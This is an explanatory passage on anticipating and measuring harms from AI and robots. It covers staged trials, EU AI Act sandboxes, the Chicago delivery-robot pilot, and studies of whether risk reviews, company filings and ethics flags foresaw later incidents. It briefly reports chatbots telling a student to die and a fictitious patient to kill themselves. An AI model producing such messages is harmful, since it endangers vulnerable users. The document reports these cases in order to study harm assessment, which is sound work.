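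A hospital and a manufacturer might agree, for instance, to measure impact by how long the robots delay people in corridors. The robots automatically record an average delay of four seconds. But one patient has stopped walking to the window because she is afraid of meeting them. When she stays in bed, the robots don't delay her, and their measured impact falls.

The official instruments also reflect choices of this kind. One question in Canada's questionnaire is which clients will suffer the most serious negative effects. In the food inspection example, the department's client is the company that owns the plant, not the workers who have to stop the production line whenever four robots crowd around a machine. A careful official could include the workers when answering other questions that refer more broadly to individuals, but the question about who will suffer most does not prompt this.

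Assessors must choose what to measure. Metcalf and colleagues recommend defining impacts to match the harms people experience as closely as possible, and involving different kinds of experts as well as the affected communities. The hospital could ask patients what had changed in their day, then count walks to the window as well as delays.

Publication helps with this problem only if the organisation explains its measures. If the hospital publishes its reassuring average of four seconds and also how it calculated that average, a patients' group can point out that it leaves out people who stay in bed.

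Outside review helps more, provided the reviewers can question the choice of measures as well as the arithmetic. A statistician and a former patient would make a better panel than two statisticians, because the statistician could confirm that the average is correct and the former patient is more likely to ask who stopped using the corridor.

Sanctions based on the agreed measure can make the problem worse. A hospital that faces a fine when the average delay exceeds five seconds will try to lower the average, and may leave one slow patient waiting for several minutes. A regulator could instead penalise the hospital for failing to answer a recorded objection from someone the robots affect. The patient would then only need to tell someone that she no longer walks to the window, and the hospital would have to investigate and reply, even if the agreed measure didn't include her walks.

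## Limited trials before full deployment

An organisation can look for harms that nobody has thought of by releasing the system to a few people or in a small area, watching what happens, and expanding only if conditions set beforehand hold. For example, a hospital that wants twelve delivery robots could start with three on one ward for two months. Someone on the ward may notice an effect that did not appear in any scenario, hazard table or red-team exercise, while the hospital can still send the robots back.

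### New technology as a social experiment

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer, was experimental in this sense, while a bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be experimental in only one respect. Engineers have run nuclear power stations for over fifty years, but they have very little experience of storing the waste, which has to stay sealed for up to 10,000 years.

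Introducing such a technology is a social experiment, whether or not anyone calls it one, because even careful anticipation misses some of its effects. Van de Poel therefore proposes running the experiment deliberately, by introducing the technology gradually, monitoring its effects and using the findings to improve it. He offers this as another way out of the Collingridge dilemma.

To decide when such an experiment is acceptable, he examined three codes for research on human subjects and adapted their rules to technology. The table condenses his 16 conditions and applies them to the hospital.

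| Aim | Conditions | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Try other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain the risks; scale up deliberately; avoid lock-in; do not undermine resilience | Simulations come first, the robots stay on one ward, and the porters keep their jobs |
| Do good and assign responsibility | Expect some social benefit; settle who runs, monitors and stops the experiment | Nurses should gain time for patients, and a named person can stop the robots |
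| Respect autonomy | Inform people; get approval from democratically legitimised bodies; let people influence the experiment and withdraw from it | Patients hear about the trial on arrival and can move to another ward |
| Be just | Protect vulnerable people; share hazards and benefits fairly; reverse harm or compensate for it | Confused patients have a member of staff nearby, and the hospital sets money aside for injuries |

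The porters keep their jobs so that patients still get lunch if the hospital stops the robots.

Van de Poel departs furthest from medicine on consent. Doctors ask each participant in a drug trial for informed consent, and two earlier writers on engineering ethics, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, proposed the same principle for technology. Van de Poel objects that it may be impossible to identify everyone a technology will affect, and that requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to society. The information people would need to consent may also not exist yet. He instead asks that people be informed and that a democratically legitimised body approve the experiment. Because a majority could still impose sacrifices on a few people, he adds the conditions on influence, withdrawal and protection.

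The right to withdraw can be hard to use. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies the framework to AI at work, where a porter who dislikes sharing a corridor with robots may have to change jobs to avoid them.

### Designing the trial

The hospital needs a baseline measure of ordinary life on the ward before the robots arrive. Staff could count how many patients walk to the window each day and how often nurses have to interrupt their work. They should count the same things on a similar ward without robots, since a flu outbreak would also keep patients in bed. The comparison will be rough, because nurses and patients move between wards. *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to a collection of papers on experiments and new technologies, describes the philosopher Peter Kroes's argument that "control", as scientists use the word, loses its standard meaning in systems of people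 and machines.

The list of harms to watch for comes from the earlier scenarios, interviews and hazard analysis. Each harm needs a measure and someone to record it. The hospital also needs a way for anyone on the ward, including visitors and night cleaners, to report effects that aren't on the list. An open question such as "What has changed since the robots came?" will draw more unexpected answers than a form with boxes for "collision" and "noise". The person who reads the answers should not work for the robots' manufacturer.

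Managers should set the thresholds before the trial starts, when they have no results to explain away. The ones below are illustrative.

| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| A robot injures someone | Stops all the robots that day |
| Robots block a corridor more than three times in a week | Adds no robots until the manufacturer has fixed the cause |
| Walks to the window fall by a fifth compared with the other ward | Postpones expansion and talks to patients |
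| Two people independently report the same unexpected effect | Starts measuring it and extends the trial by a month |

Someone must also have the authority to halt the trial, preferably someone whose budget or reputation does not depend on its success. Before OpenAI's GPT-4o update, some testers noticed that the model's behaviour seemed off, but they could not stop the release. Winfield and colleagues propose a governance board for robot swarms that would have more power. It would decide when a swarm's probation ends, based on how often the robots do something unusual. If an accident harmed someone, the operators might have to remove the whole swarm. An independent team would investigate before the robots returned, and the board would resume the close monitoring used during probation.

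### Regulatory sandboxes in the EU

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product under a regulator's supervision before putting it on the market. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, traces the idea to British financial regulation in 2016.

Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline, either alone or jointly with other states. A company and the supervising authority agree on a plan for a limited period, which may include tests in real-world conditions. If nobody can effectively mitigate a significant risk, the authority can suspend the test temporarily or permanently. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which it may publish only if the company agrees. The company remains liable for damage to third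 parties, but it avoids fines under the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith.

Progress has been slow. According to a count that Marcelin cites, only Spain had a working AI sandbox in August 2025, which began with 12 high-risk systems. The European Commission published draft rules for running the sandboxes that December but had not adopted them when Marcelin wrote in April 2026. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) finds that member states face considerable difficulty building the capacity to run them.

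On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed common principles for sandboxes of every kind. The principles include procedures to suspend or end experiments that could cause harm, as The Brussels Times reported in *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). They are a non-binding recommendation, but Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, thinks the proposal behind them could help build a shared European culture of innovation.

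Companies can also test some high-risk systems outside a sandbox. Under Article 60 of the Act, the national authority must approve the test plan, but the plan generally counts as approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. The test can last up to six months, plus another six if the company gives notice. Article 61 requires informed consent from each participant, a requirement that van de Poel considers unworkable for many technologies.

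A sandbox provides two parts of a sound trial: a written plan and an authority that can stop the testing. But Article 57 does not require a baseline or a way for bystanders to report problems, so the authority would have to write these into the plan. Most of the Article's stated objectives concern legal certainty, innovation and market access. A company could spend its whole time in the sandbox checking that its robot complies with the Act, and learn little about how the robot affects a ward. Marcelin also warns that companies may pick the country with the least strict sandbox.

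### What a trial without injuries proves

Suppose a company's delivery robots make 3,000 deliveries and injure nobody. This and the other figures in this example are illustrative. If each delivery has the same small probability p of causing an injury, independently of the others, the chance of no injuries in n deliveries is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

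p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 deliveries and no injuries, the limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If the company expanded to 20,000 deliveries a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 20 injuries a day. The table shows how long ten robots, each making 20 deliveries a day, would need to gather stronger evidence.

| Deliveries without injury | Upper limit on the rate | Injuries a day in the full fleet, at that limit | Time for ten robots |
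|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 200 | 1.5 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 15 days |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 300 days |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.1 | Over 8 years |

The limit is an upper bound. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, and the trial results can't show which. A single injury in the 3,000 deliveries would raise the limit to about 4.7/3,000, or 32 injuries a day for the full fleet.

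The calculation is also valid only if the trial resembles later use. Three thousand deliveries in July provide little evidence of how a robot will handle ice. In June 2026 the robot company Starship was moving its 1,200 robots from more than 60 college campuses to cities, as King (2026) reported in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*. A clean record among students would be weaker evidence of safety on a street with many prams and walking frames.

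Finally, the rule applies only to harms that someone would have recorded. If nobody asks patients whether the robots frighten them, researchers can't use 3,000 deliveries without a complaint to set an upper limit on how many patients are afraid.

### Too few robots and too little time

A trial with ten robots cannot reveal effects that appear only with a thousand, however many deliveries the ten make. A thousand robots might fill every dropped kerb at lunchtime, or lead restaurants to stop hiring couriers. Following van de Poel's condition on scaling up, a company could go from 10 robots to 30, then 100, then 300, treating each step as a new trial with its own thresholds. It can also crowd its robots on purpose, since ten in one corridor will show more about congestion than ten spread over a hospital. Neither approach would show what happens to couriers' jobs across a city.

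Most pilots end before slow social effects appear. A patient may start avoiding the corridor within days, but neighbours who used to chat while collecting parcels for each other might take years to drift apart. Testing under Article 60 could end after six or even twelve months without anyone noticing. The company can keep measuring after it expands, and can leave one district without robots for comparison. But stopping will be harder by then, so a trial eases the Collingridge dilemma mainly for effects that appear quickly.

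### Delivery robots in Chicago

In Chicago, for example, the City Council approved a pilot for pavement delivery robots in 2022. The mayor at the time, quoted in the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*, expected it to help the city work out how the robots could fit in with existing pavement traffic. Coco Robotics started in three areas in December 2024, according to Axios' *Coco the food delivery robot is now in Chicago* (2024). A second company, Serve Robotics, followed in September 2025. About 100 robots were operating by March 2026, according to Hoodline's *1st ward alderman slams brakes on sidewalk robots after neighborhood revolt* (2026).

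The city could learn of problems in two ways. Its permits require the companies to report injuries, according to CBS News, and Popular Science reported that the city added a category for the robots to 311, its line for non-emergency complaints. The 311 line probably brought in many more reports. AllMind AI's *Food delivery robots get mixed reception in Chicago*, a summary for investors and not an official count, mentions five safety incidents reported to the city in a year and hundreds of public complaints.

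In 2026, delivery robots from Coco and Serve crashed into Chicago bus shelters and shattered the glass. The two city departments in charge of the pilot confirmed the crashes in a joint statement, quoted by Government Technology, and contacted the companies to find out why they happened. Coco called its crash a "rare, isolated event" and promised to pay for the repair, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. But both companies' robots failed in the same way, which suggests that glass shelters were a hazard for this kind of machine. Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near them.

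On 31 August 2026, a woman out running filmed a cluster of Coco delivery robots clogging a Chicago pavement. The company said a deployment error had made several robots change route at once as they left their station, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). This happened almost 21 months after Coco's launch, and a trial with one robot could not have revealed it. Smaller clusters may have formed earlier without anyone filming them.

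The companies fixed their own machines, but Alderman Daniel La Spata refused to let the robots expand across the 1st Ward after 83.7% of survey respondents strongly disagreed with the plan, WBEZ reported. People who dislike the robots were probably more likely to respond, so the figure may overstate the opposition. The existing service continued, and the whole pilot will end in May 2027 unless the City Council extends it.

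Thousands of residents signed a petition asking the city to pause the pilot until it published safety findings. Chicago has published such findings before. In their evaluation of an e-scooter pilot, the same two departments described both better access to transport and unsolved problems, and recommended a second pilot (City of Chicago, 2020).

### The first people at risk

Critics object that such trials use the first users as test subjects. Defenders usually reply that a full release does the same to more people. In the illustrative example, if the true injury rate is 1 in 1,000, the 15-day trial of 3,000 deliveries would injure about three people. The full fleet would injure about 300 in the same time, perhaps without anyone keeping count.

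This is a good argument for running a trial instead of releasing the whole fleet at once. It does not justify a trial when a simulation could have revealed the danger, or when nobody can reasonably expect the robots to benefit society. Van de Poel's conditions rule out both kinds of trial. They do not require the expected benefit to outweigh the harm, because he thinks people usually know too little about an experimental technology to compare the two.

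Reducing the total number of injuries doesn't make the risk fair either. The three injured people may all live in one neighbourhood, while the rest of the city gets robots that their injuries made safer. They may not even use the service. Hoodline notes that customers in Chicago can opt out of robot delivery in their ordering apps. Pedestrians who never order anything still encounter the robots on the pavement.

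Protecting vulnerable people by leaving them out of a trial can put them at risk later. If the hospital keeps its robots away from frail patients, it will learn little about how the robots affect them, and full deployment will then expose all of them at once. The hospital could add a ward with frail patients as a separate, later step, with fewer robots than before and a staff member walking beside each one.

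## How well the methods have worked

Most studies of these methods measure whether people like them, how many harms people name with them, or how relevant the suggestions seem, as with RiskLens's win rates. Researchers have rarely compared what assessors wrote with what happened once the system was in use, though this comparison is needed to find out whether a method works.

### Three measures of success

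Suppose a hospital's review names 20 harms that its delivery robots might cause. In the first year the robots cause 10 harms, and 6 of them were on the list.

| Measure | Question | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | What share of the harms that occurred had the assessors named? | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Accuracy | What share of the named harms occurred? | 6 of 20, or 30% |
| Effect | Did the hospital change anything because of the review? | The robots now wait for each other at ward doors |

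Assessors can raise coverage by naming 200 harms instead of 20, but their accuracy will probably fall, and the hospital will have to read 200 entries. An unlikely harm may still be worth naming if it is severe, so low accuracy is not always a fault. Vague wording raises both coverage and accuracy without making the list more useful. An entry that consists only of "loss of autonomy" will match something in almost any year, so the assessors should decide beforehand what would count as a match.

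Measured coverage and accuracy also depend on someone noticing the harms. Brey warns that important moral problems can stay hidden because a technology is complex or opaque. A correct warning about such a problem will look like a mistake if nobody checks whether the harm occurred.

A method's effect on a deployment seems easier to observe, but a hospital that changed its robots after using the method might have changed them anyway, for example because a competitor's model already waited at doors. The change may also do nothing to reduce the harm.

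### Warnings that prevent the harm

A correct warning can look false because people acted on it. Suppose a hospital is warned that its robots will form convoys in the corridors, so it makes them wait at ward doors. If no convoy forms, an observer cannot tell whether acting on the warning prevented one or the warning was wrong from the start.

Measuring coverage as the share of harms that occurred which assessors had named can make a good review look useless. Suppose a hospital's robots would cause 10 harms without a review. The assessors name 8 of them, and the hospital prevents all 8. Only the 2 unnamed harms occur, so the measured coverage is 0%. If the hospital had ignored the warnings, all 10 harms would have occurred and the measured coverage would have been 80%.

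One way to correct for this is to measure accuracy separately for the warnings that nobody acted on. Suppose the hospital acts on 10 of 20 warnings. One of those 10 harms occurs anyway, and so do six of the 10 it ignored. Overall accuracy is 7 out of 20, or 35%, but accuracy for the ignored warnings is 60%. If the warnings it acted on were equally accurate, six of those harms would have occurred without the changes, so the changes prevented about five. But a sensible hospital deals with the most likely harms first, so the ignored warnings would be the weaker ones, and the true accuracy of the whole list would be higher than 60%.

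A better comparison needs a place where nothing changed. The hospital could introduce the waiting rule on one ward a month before a similar one and count blocked corridors on both. It should not delay its response to a warning about injuries in this way, because that would leave a known danger in place for the sake of a measurement.

### Company warnings and later incidents

American securities law requires listed companies to disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. These disclosures are made in public, dated filings, so a company cannot backdate a warning. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used the filings to check which AI harms companies had warned about.

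The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. They used language models to sort both into the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, and the results agreed closely with a human coder's. For 1,901 incidents, they had a company's filings from both before and after the incident, where the company had provided or used the system. They counted an incident as disclosed in advance if the company had already warned about that type of risk.

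Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 852 of the 1,901 incidents, or 44.8%. The share was 62% for system failures, such as false output or a security weakness, but only 1% for harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation or the concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the first type of risk but not the second.

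A company that warns about everything will match many incidents by chance. To check for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. After shuffling, 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society would have counted as disclosed in advance, compared with actual figures of 62% and 1%. Chance therefore explains much of the figure for system failures, but not why the figure for harms to society is so low.

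Companies now disclose more. The share of incidents for which they disclosed the type of risk neither before nor after the incident fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Broader wording may explain some of this improvement, because almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Similarly, companies' cybersecurity warnings became less closely associated with later breaches after official guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose the risk whether or not they were particularly exposed to it.

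These filings are a poor substitute for ethics reviews because companies write them for investors, so a harm to outsiders belongs in them only if it could cost the company money. The 44.8% reflects what companies told their shareholders, and their engineers may have foreseen much more. But researchers could apply the same method to documents meant to protect the public. For instance, they could compare the impact assessments that Canada publishes with later complaints.

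### A 2021 list of risks in hindsight

In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) described 21 risks and marked each as "observed" or "anticipated". They completed the report in the summer of 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. They marked eleven of the risks as observed, so only the other ten test their foresight.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of this list with later events. The nearest equivalent concerns another 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Its writers look back on it after two years in VentureBeat's *With GPT-4, dangers of stochastic parrots remain, say researchers*, but they are not neutral judges of their own warnings.

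The table compares the list with six kinds of harm that people have since reported. All but the chatbot's message to the student come from the generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues examined. The six cases are illustrations and do not measure how well the list anticipated harms.

| Later harm | What the 2021 list contained | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot tells a student to die | A medical chatbot that told a fictitious patient to kill themselves, and a warning that people may use chatbots as therapists | Close |
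| Students use AI to cheat | One sentence about cheating in exams, in the section on fraud | Close, but easy to overlook |
| Criminals use deepfakes of executives to defraud companies | Scams in which a language model imitates a colleague's or relative's writing | Partial |
| People present false AI-generated information in court | Users who follow bad legal advice and break the law or lose money | Partial |
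| AI-written submissions overwhelm magazine editors | Artists who lose income to AI imitations, and fake research papers | Partial |
| People make pornographic deepfakes of someone without their knowledge | Nothing, because the report excluded models that combine language with images | None |

A strict grader would probably accept two of these matches and a generous grader five, so any score would depend heavily on the rule for matching. The court cases are particularly hard to grade. Weidinger and colleagues correctly identified false legal information as dangerous, but they described a user who harms himself by believing it. A courtroom judge who read their report would have had no particular reason to start checking citations.

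The emphasis a report gives each harm also matters. The report has a section on scams, with an invented example, but only one sentence on exam cheating, at the end of a paragraph about impersonation. A head teacher could have read the whole report and still not thought of changing how the school sets homework.

The pornographic deepfakes show how a review can miss a harm that falls outside its scope. Weidinger and colleagues said that systems combining language with vision or robotics needed separate assessments, and that they had probably missed risks that would only become visible over time. Those limits were reasonable for one report, but a reader who treated its 21 risks as a complete list for generative AI would have missed a serious harm.

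Incidents involving children could also test the 2021 list. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collects 1,331 AI incidents involving children, and its categories include worsening mental health and dependency. The 2021 list included the risk that conversational agents would encourage excessive use and reduce well-being. Researchers could check how many of the incidents match that risk and how many involve something the list left out.

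### Checking the forecasts

A short blog post, *What is anticipatory ethics about?*, objects that neither Brey nor later reviews of anticipatory ethics evaluate how well any forecasting method performs. It adds that an ethicist often needs two forecasts, one of an unintended consequence and another of that consequence's effects. Relying on two forecasts is riskier than relying on one. In the Lindqvists' kitchen, the first forecast would be that dinners get shorter, and the second that Maja stops telling her parents about school.

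The post also claims that these forecasts are no better than chance but gives no figures. The narrower complaint is fairer, because Brey wanted experts to judge whether a forecast is plausible before ethicists rely on it, which is different from counting later how many forecasts came true.

Brey himself had made a similar complaint about ETICA, a European method for assessing new information technologies. Its researchers collected ethical issues from government documents, company visions and academic papers, expecting many sources to be more reliable than one. Brey argued that they should independently assess the predictions and the methods behind them, not just combine the predictions. He acknowledged that the researchers had done some checking.

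Defenders of anticipation often argue that people can map possible harms without predicting which will occur. This defense fits the later version of the method by Umbrello and colleagues better than Brey's original, which aimed to predict what would happen and when. But even a map made without predictions can omit harms that later occur, so the people who make it should still check it for omissions.

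### Whether reviews change the research

Researchers at Stanford University must complete an Ethics and Society Review before they can receive a grant from a large AI institute. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that an ordinary research ethics board was not enough because, under American rules, those boards should protect the people who take part in a study but should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying its results.

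Applicants to the Stanford programme describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. At least two members of a panel, which includes philosophers, doctors and computer scientists, then respond. At first, applicants often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began requiring them to explain what they would do about each risk.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. One large project was developing AI tutors. The panel pointed out that software trained to keep pupils engaged over the long term might concentrate on those least likely to drop out, at the expense of poorer pupils. The researchers promised to work with experts in educational equity. The panel also asked whether the software might replace teachers,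 and the researchers agreed to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present.

Of the 35 lead researchers on small projects, 23 answered a survey. All 23 were willing to use the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced their project's design. If none of the 12 who didn't answer felt any influence, the share among all 35 would be about 38%. Bernstein and colleagues had no measure of the researchers' attitudes before the review, and a few applicants had chosen the programme partly because of it. The survey is good evidence that researchers will accept such a review, but it does not show that the finished systems did less harm.

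Without a requirement, researchers have less reason to discuss harm. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes that funders' application criteria tend to focus on benefits to the public. In a 2023 study, Kimberly Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists, who generally thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their work but rarely did so. They had no formal process for it, and academia rewarded quick publication.

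In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. It replaced the statements with a checklist the following year. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues (2021) and Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues (2022) studied the statements researchers had written. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that such studies find that discussion of harms and limitations varies, but do not examine whether ethics reviews shape the research itself.

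Nishi and colleagues studied submissions to ICLR, another major AI conference, where reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. They found 2,498 flagged submissions and looked for later public versions of those that had not been accepted. For 446 papers, they compared the submitted and later versions to see whether the researchers had dealt with the concern.

No relevant change was found in 217 papers (49%). In another 153 (34%), the researchers had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph about limitations. Only 76 (17%) had new methods or procedures, such as removing people's names from the data or testing the system for safety.

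The team also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Researchers often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the conference rejected the paper. Three researchers agreed to interviews, and one described peer review as closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the work.

The 17% may be too low, because a researcher who abandoned a project after an ethics flag would not appear among the 446, or too high, because some of the 76 changes could have had other causes. Some flags were probably also mistaken, and in those cases leaving the research unchanged was the right response.

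Stanford's 58% counts researchers who felt an influence, while ICLR's 17% counts changes that outsiders could find in a paper, so the figures don't show that Stanford's review was three times as effective. Stanford's review could plausibly be more effective, though, because its panel comments before researchers have collected their data, and they cannot receive the money until they respond. At ICLR the research is usually almost finished, and the reviewers lose their influence once they reject the paper. Nishi and colleagues recommend earlier reviews and want researchers to disclose previous ethics flags when they submit a paper elsewhere.

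A funder could test the effect of early review more directly. It could keep each project's original plan, review a randomly chosen half of the projects, and ask outsiders to compare the plans with the finished work without knowing which projects were reviewed.

### Estimating what a review missed

A company about to release a product cannot wait years to measure coverage, but it can get a rough estimate by having two teams review the product separately and checking how many of the same harms they find. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark and release the fish from one catch, then count how many marked fish appear in a second.

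Suppose one team finds 20 harms, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20 harms, or half. If it is equally good at finding other harms, its 15 must be about half of the total, so the total is about 30. In general,

estimated total = (first team's harms × second team's harms) / harms in common

which here is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different harms, so about 5 remain.

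Software engineers have used this method to decide whether to inspect a program again. In 1992, Stephen Eick and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories used it to estimate how many faults reviewers had missed in software designs that had not yet been coded.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently. Two teams that never speak to each other can still break this assumption by using the same list of risks. In the next example, the true number of harms is 30, and both teams use a published list that includes 15 of them.

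| | On the list | Not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms that exist | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| First team finds | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Second team finds | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Both teams find | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Neither team finds | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The teams again find 20 and 15 harms, but now they have 13 in common because the list directed them to the same ones. The estimated total falls to 20 × 15 / 13, or about 23. Together they have found 22 different harms, so the company would think only one remained, when there are eight.

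Calculating the two columns separately removes the error in this example. The estimate is 15 × 12 / 12 = 15 for harms on the list and 5 × 3 / 1 = 15 for the others. But the second estimate depends on a single shared harm. If the teams had shared two, it would have fallen to 7.5. Giving the teams different methods from the start is safer. For example, one could use a hazard table while the other interviews night cleaners and patients.

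Someone also has to decide which of the two teams' entries describe the same harm. One team may write "robots block the corridor" and the other "a patient on crutches cannot get past". In the original example, counting two more pairs as matches would raise the overlap from 10 to 12 and lower the estimated number of missed harms from 5 to 2. Counting two fewer would raise the estimate to between 10 and 11. The person who decides should not know which answer the company would prefer.

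The estimate covers only harms that at least one team had some chance of finding. If there were 20 more harms that would take years to develop and that neither team could have imagined, the lists and the estimate of 30 would not change. The lists may also include harms that would never occur, so the estimate is for the number of concerns such teams could raise, and the company still has to judge how many of them are real.
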